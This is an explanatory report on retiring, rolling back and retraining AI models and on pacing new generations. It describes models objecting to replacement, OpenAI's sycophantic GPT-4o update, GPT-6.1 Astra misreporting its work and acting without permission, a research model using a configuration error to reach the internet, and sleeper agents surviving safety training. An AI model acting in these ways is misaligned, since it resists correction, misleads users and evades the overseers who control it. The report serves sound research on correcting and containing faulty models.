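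The weakest step in Anima Labs' argument is the claim that the record of how companies treat models affects how later models behave. Tice and colleagues found that stories about badly behaved AI had much less effect on a model than stories about well-behaved AI. Those stories described how AIs act, not how companies treat them, so the experiment didn't test Anima Labs' claim directly, but it gives no reason to think that a few sad accounts of retirement would outweigh many examples of good behaviour. The point about hidden preferences is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of relationships between companies and models. Any training that changes what a model says more than what it does will mislead the people testing the model.

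The fall in objections has several possible explanations:

- Training may really have changed how newer models regard replacement, as Anthropic intends.
- Training may have changed only their answers. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, suspects that Anthropic applied shallow fixes to problems with that model's welfare and that the model saw through them.
- Newer models may know that Anthropic keeps old weights, and so have less to object to.
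- They may have adapted in the harmful way that Starlight describes.

Some experiments could separate these explanations, which interviews alone can't do. Researchers could tell a newer model that the company will erase its weights. If its calm depends on the promise to keep them, its objections should return. Researchers could also give the model a chance to interfere with its replacement in an unfamiliar scenario, then compare what it does with what it said. A large difference would suggest that training had mainly changed what the model says. Starlight's explanation would be much harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of psychological damage in a language model.

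Some writers doubt that a sensible AI would mind being retired. The forum essay *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* notes that companies stop using internal research checkpoints much sooner than released models. It also argues that an AI with goals in the world should care far more about whether humanity avoids an AI catastrophe than about a period out of service, as long as someone keeps its weights. This is persuasive for an AI that cares about outcomes and trusts that its weights will be kept. It doesn't apply to an AI that values its own continued activity, and Anima Labs thinks it has found this kind of AI.

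Anima Labs replies that storing a released model's weights preserves only part of what is lost when the model is retired. A research checkpoint has little connection with the outside world, while a released model is part of conversations, working relationships and communities. These break up or find a substitute while the model is unavailable, and a company's promise that it can restore a model doesn't mean that it will. The loss to users is real. Whether the model also loses something depends on what counts as the model and whether it has interests, and nobody has settled either question.

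### What researchers lose

Retiring models makes published experiments harder to repeat. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and OpenAI retired o1 a year later, so outsiders can no longer use either company's API to rerun the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiment with the same models. Zhao and colleagues' 2026 study of agents with harmless memories included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on November 30 of that year, and GPT-4o, whose last API versions will be retired within weeks.

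Losing access to a retired model also makes it harder to compare models over time. To separate a new model's contribution from a new scaffold's, researchers need to run the old model in the new scaffold. They also need the old model to run tests invented after its retirement. Without it, if evaluators discover a new kind of deception in 2027, they may not be able to check whether models from 2025 already showed it.

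Researchers can partly work around this by testing each model alongside its successor while both are available and adding up the differences, but the errors also accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four has a standard error of 2 × √4 = 4 points. Every comparison must also use the same test, so the method doesn't help with tests devised later.

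Once most commercial models are retired, only the developer can still run them. An outside researcher who wants to know whether a fault is new or has been there for several generations has to ask the company for access or rely on its account. Anyone who has saved a copy of a model with openly published weights can keep running it, but these models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

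## Correcting a fault by replacement, rollback or retraining

A developer that finds a fault in a system can replace it with another model, return it to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain it to remove the fault. These remedies require different knowledge and have different drawbacks.

| | Adopt another model | Return to a checkpoint | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | That the other model lacks the fault | When the fault began | How to recognize the fault |
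| How long it takes | Hours or days if a good model is ready, perhaps months if not | About a day in the best-documented case | A training run and a new round of tests |
| What the developer loses | Anything useful that only the faulty model had learned | Everything the system learned after the checkpoint | Possibly some skills that depend on the same weights |
| How the fault can survive | The other model has the same ancestry, data or training setup | The checkpoint is too recent, or the same experience teaches the fault again | The fault lies dormant, or the system learns to hide it |

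Developers often combine these remedies. They may also add an instruction to the system prompt, which is quick but leaves the cause in place.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline of a commercial rollback. OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday, they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to avoid causing new problems. The rollback was complete about five days after the update first went out.

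OpenAI rolled back the update before it understood what had caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when assessed separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The engineers only had to know which update had introduced the fault, and its date made it easy to identify. The rollback also removed the useful changes, at least until OpenAI could add them again without the fault.

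The older version was less sycophantic but probably not free of the fault. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The company also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the problem worse, and restoring an old model doesn't change those memories.

None of the checks before release had stopped the fault. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. At the time, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and a bad result didn't necessarily stop a launch. It afterwards promised to let problems such as deception block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

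### A model withdrawn before release

OpenAI blocked a release over deception in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release the model in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to laziness than earlier models, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

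This correction disrupted users much less than the one in 2025, because none of them had come to depend on the model and they only missed out on an improvement. A successor arrived fairly soon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 50 days after the news of the cancellation.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had fixed the fault. The new model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, which count exceeding set limits as cheating. That is encouraging evidence that it respects permissions, but weaker evidence that it reports its own actions honestly. Outsiders can't measure the improvement by running GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tasks. They also can't tell from the version numbers whether OpenAI retrained the rejected model or went back to an earlier checkpoint and built a different model from it.

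Replacing a model does not fix a fault in the systems around it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed after changing its security (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A different model in the same setup could have found the same error. The model's willingness to use the error is a separate fault, which better security would contain but not remove.

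### A learner with sixty days of checkpoints

Rolling back GPT-4o was fairly simple because the fault arrived with one update. When a system learns every day, it may be less obvious when a fault began. Suppose a company saves such a system every night. The system passed a reliable test 60 days ago, and today it shows a serious fault. The fault is equally likely to have begun on any of those 60 days, and it has persisted since.

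The company can restore the system to its state from 60 days ago, which removes the fault but also everything the system has learned since. Restoring a later state keeps some of that learning but may also keep the fault.

| Days of learning given up | Days of learning kept | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100% |
| 15 | 45 | 75% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 54 | 6 | 10% |
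| 60 | 0 | 0% |

Going back 30 days may look like a sensible compromise, but it usually isn't. Let C be the harm from leaving the fault in place, measured in days of learning that would be worth as much. If the company gives up d days, its expected cost is

d + C(1 − d/60) = C + d(1 − C/60)

When C is greater than 60, each extra day of rollback lowers the cost, so the company should roll back all the way. When C is less than 60, each extra day raises the cost, so it shouldn't roll back at all. A partial rollback can make sense if the company has some evidence about when the fault began, or if the system learned much more on some days than on others.

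The company does better to find out when the fault appeared, which a binary search through the saved states can do in at most six steps. It then restores the last sound state and loses 30.5 days of learning on average, about half of what it would lose by going all the way back.

The search depends on a good test. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but misses the fault in 20% of faulty states. After a single miss, the search moves towards later states, all of which are faulty, so the company restores a faulty one. About half the steps test a faulty state, so the chance of completing all six steps without a miss is about 0.9⁶, or 53%. The company therefore has a 47% chance of restoring a faulty system and believing it is sound. Running the test three times at each step reduces this to about 2% if the misses are independent, which they may not be. For example, if the fault appears only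 when a customer mentions a refund and the test doesn't include that case, repeating the test won't help.

The company might also recover some of the lost learning. If the fault began on day 20, the company could restore the state from the night of day 19 and retrain it on the records of days 21 to 60. In principle, this would recover 40 of the 41 lost days. But those records contain the faulty system's answers and decisions, and training on them could bring the fault back. The risk is greater because the restored system shares nearly all its weights with the faulty one, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared base. Records of customers' requests, or of what people wrote, would be safer to reuse than the system's output.

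If the system learns only through written notes, the company can delete the suspicious ones and keep the rest. This is usually easier than restoring a checkpoint, but it can fail when the harm comes from a combination of many notes that are harmless individually.

A rollback also changes nothing outside the system. For example, a customer-service agent that has learned to grant unreasonable refunds will stop granting them after a rollback, but the company has already paid the earlier ones. Other agents may have copied its notes. If high ratings taught it the habit, it could easily relearn it from next month's ratings unless the company changes what it rewards.

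The system must not be able to alter the checkpoints or the program that restores them. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to revise its own improvement procedure might also change the procedures for auditing and rollback. They also cite a 2026 survey that found little evidence of researchers repairing such a system and then letting it resume learning. The results of rollback in practice are therefore uncertain.

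### Whether retraining removes misalignment

Retraining can keep most of what the system has learned, so it is attractive when a rollback would lose a lot of that learning. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) tested retraining on a known problem in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour becomes misaligned much more broadly.

The experiment fine-tuned a small open model with 4 billion weights to hack coding tasks. In one version of the training, the model also judged whether its own answers were ethical, using a prompt based on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. When it judged an answer unethical, the system produced an ethical alternative and trained the model to prefer it. Training reduced a combined error,

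L = L(task) + 0.1 × L(alignment)

where L(task) measures how badly the model does the coding task and L(alignment) how far it prefers unethical answers to ethical ones. The small factor of 0.1 kept the alignment part from interfering with the task. The model learned to hack code about as well as before, and training took only about 3% longer.

A larger model then scored the answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with the extra training and 85 without it. This difference is hard to interpret, because the larger model often gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with. An existing method that directly adjusts a model's internal patterns scored 90, so the new method has little or no clear advantage over it.

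Kolář also tested repair by giving the extra training to checkpoints taken from the ordinary fine-tuning run at different stages of misalignment. All of them recovered, so misalignment never became irreversible, at least in this small model. Training on good answers alone did not work, and the model also needed bad answers to move away from. The need for bad answers may depend on the fault, since adding honest answers was enough to remove most of the censorship that a Llama model picked up from a Qwen model.

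The method failed on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger activates a hidden behaviour. While the behaviour was dormant, the model flagged no problems in its own answers, so the training had nothing to correct. Once triggered, the model flagged the misalignment and the training removed it. A developer can therefore use this method if they already know the trigger, but may otherwise conclude that the model is fine. The original sleeper-agent experiments (Hubinger et al., 2024) also found that such behaviour could persist through safety training.

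Kolář argues that if the original model is ethical, each stronger model trained this way will be too. The sleeper agent shows that this is too optimistic, because the method relies on the faulty model to judge itself. It can correct only behaviour that the model displays and still sees as a fault. A human reviewer or an unrelated model could recognise some of the faults that the model doesn't, but neither can correct behaviour that never appears.

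Retraining has had mixed results elsewhere too. A short round of safety training only partly restored the safety that self-training agents had lost, and penalizing visible misbehaviour has taught some models to hide it. Retraining is therefore a reasonable remedy when the developer can trigger the fault at will and check for it in situations the retraining didn't cover. For a fault that appears rarely or unpredictably, it is safer to roll the system back to a state from before the fault began, if such a state exists.

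### The interval between generations

A fault is easier to contain before the faulty model has helped to build the next one. After that, the developer may also have to correct the successor and any code and training data that the faulty model produced. The time between generations therefore roughly limits how long the developer has to correct the fault. That time can be short at OpenAI, whose *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, 75 days before the card for GPT-6.2.

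*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation in November, along with some steps Anthropic would take by itself. One proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait considerably. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

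Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that says the main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. One commenter asked whether it was only a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

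The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far each measure would postpone advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Training delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
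| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figure for the longest wait rests on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind.

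A six-week training delay gives the company's staff six weeks to improve the alignment of the next model before its training begins, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That time is valuable if the staff know what to fix and roughly how, but it helps much less with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Unlike a training delay, a waiting period also lets testers examine the finished model before it influences its successors. How long they need depends on the fault. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o about two days after the update reached all users, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before then.

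Rare faults also take time to appear. If a fault occurs once in a million tasks and evaluators can check 10,000 tasks a day, they have a 13% chance of seeing it within 14 days, 45% within 60 days and 59% within 90 days. Anthropic's rule restricts only research on capabilities, so the company could release the model during the wait and also learn from customers' use, but this would expose those customers to any fault the model had.

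Critics object that all these periods are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where its makers could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Häggström thinks that Anthropic should stop, whatever its rivals do. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. In the November essay, Amodei had already rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

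This disagreement is largely about what kind of fault remains. If most remaining faults resemble GPT-4o's flattery, which testers could recognize and engineers could undo, a few months between generations would help a lot. If advanced models have dormant aims that current tests can't reveal, another 90 days of the same tests would probably make little difference.

### How easy it is to reverse a replacement

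Replacing a model becomes harder to reverse as people come to depend on the new one. Customers adjust their instructions and tools to a model, and some become attached to it, as some GPT-4o users did. A developer that has saved a retired model's weights can restore it for them, but it would also have to find hardware to run the model and support the older tools again.

Developers depend on their models too. Claude models, for example, write most of Anthropic's code. If Anthropic discovered that one of them had been planting subtle flaws, it could switch to an older model the same day, but the flawed code would remain until someone found it. Reviewing the code might take much longer than replacing the model, and the reviewers would probably want an AI model's help.

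A developer has fewer useful alternatives when its models share a common ancestor or training data. If a fault comes from pretraining, every checkpoint made after pretraining may have it, and so may the previous generation if it used the same data. A developer whose current model cheats gains little by returning to an older one that cheats just as often. The developer may have to retrain the model or build another from different data, which takes much longer than switching. A rival's model might lack the fault, but few AI companies would want to run their business on it.

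Competition gives a company a strong reason to keep a faulty new model in service and patch it rather than return to an older one. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, as it has recently, returning to a model 75 days older shortens the tasks the company's model can handle by about 35%.

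Companies sometimes slow down despite competitive pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, and Anthropic delayed its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But both companies were holding back future models. Withdrawing a profitable model that millions of people already use is harder. The 2025 rollback is only a partial precedent, because the faulty version had been in full service for just a few days.

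A company with a system that keeps learning would face the same pressures, and it might lose more by rolling back. A developer that withdraws a frozen model still has the data and methods to build another. Much of what a lasting system has learned may exist only in its weights, and customers would notice at once if it forgot two months of their work. Frequent checkpoints and tests would reduce the loss. If the company in the earlier example had run a reliable test every night, it would have found the fault within a day and lost only one day of learning.
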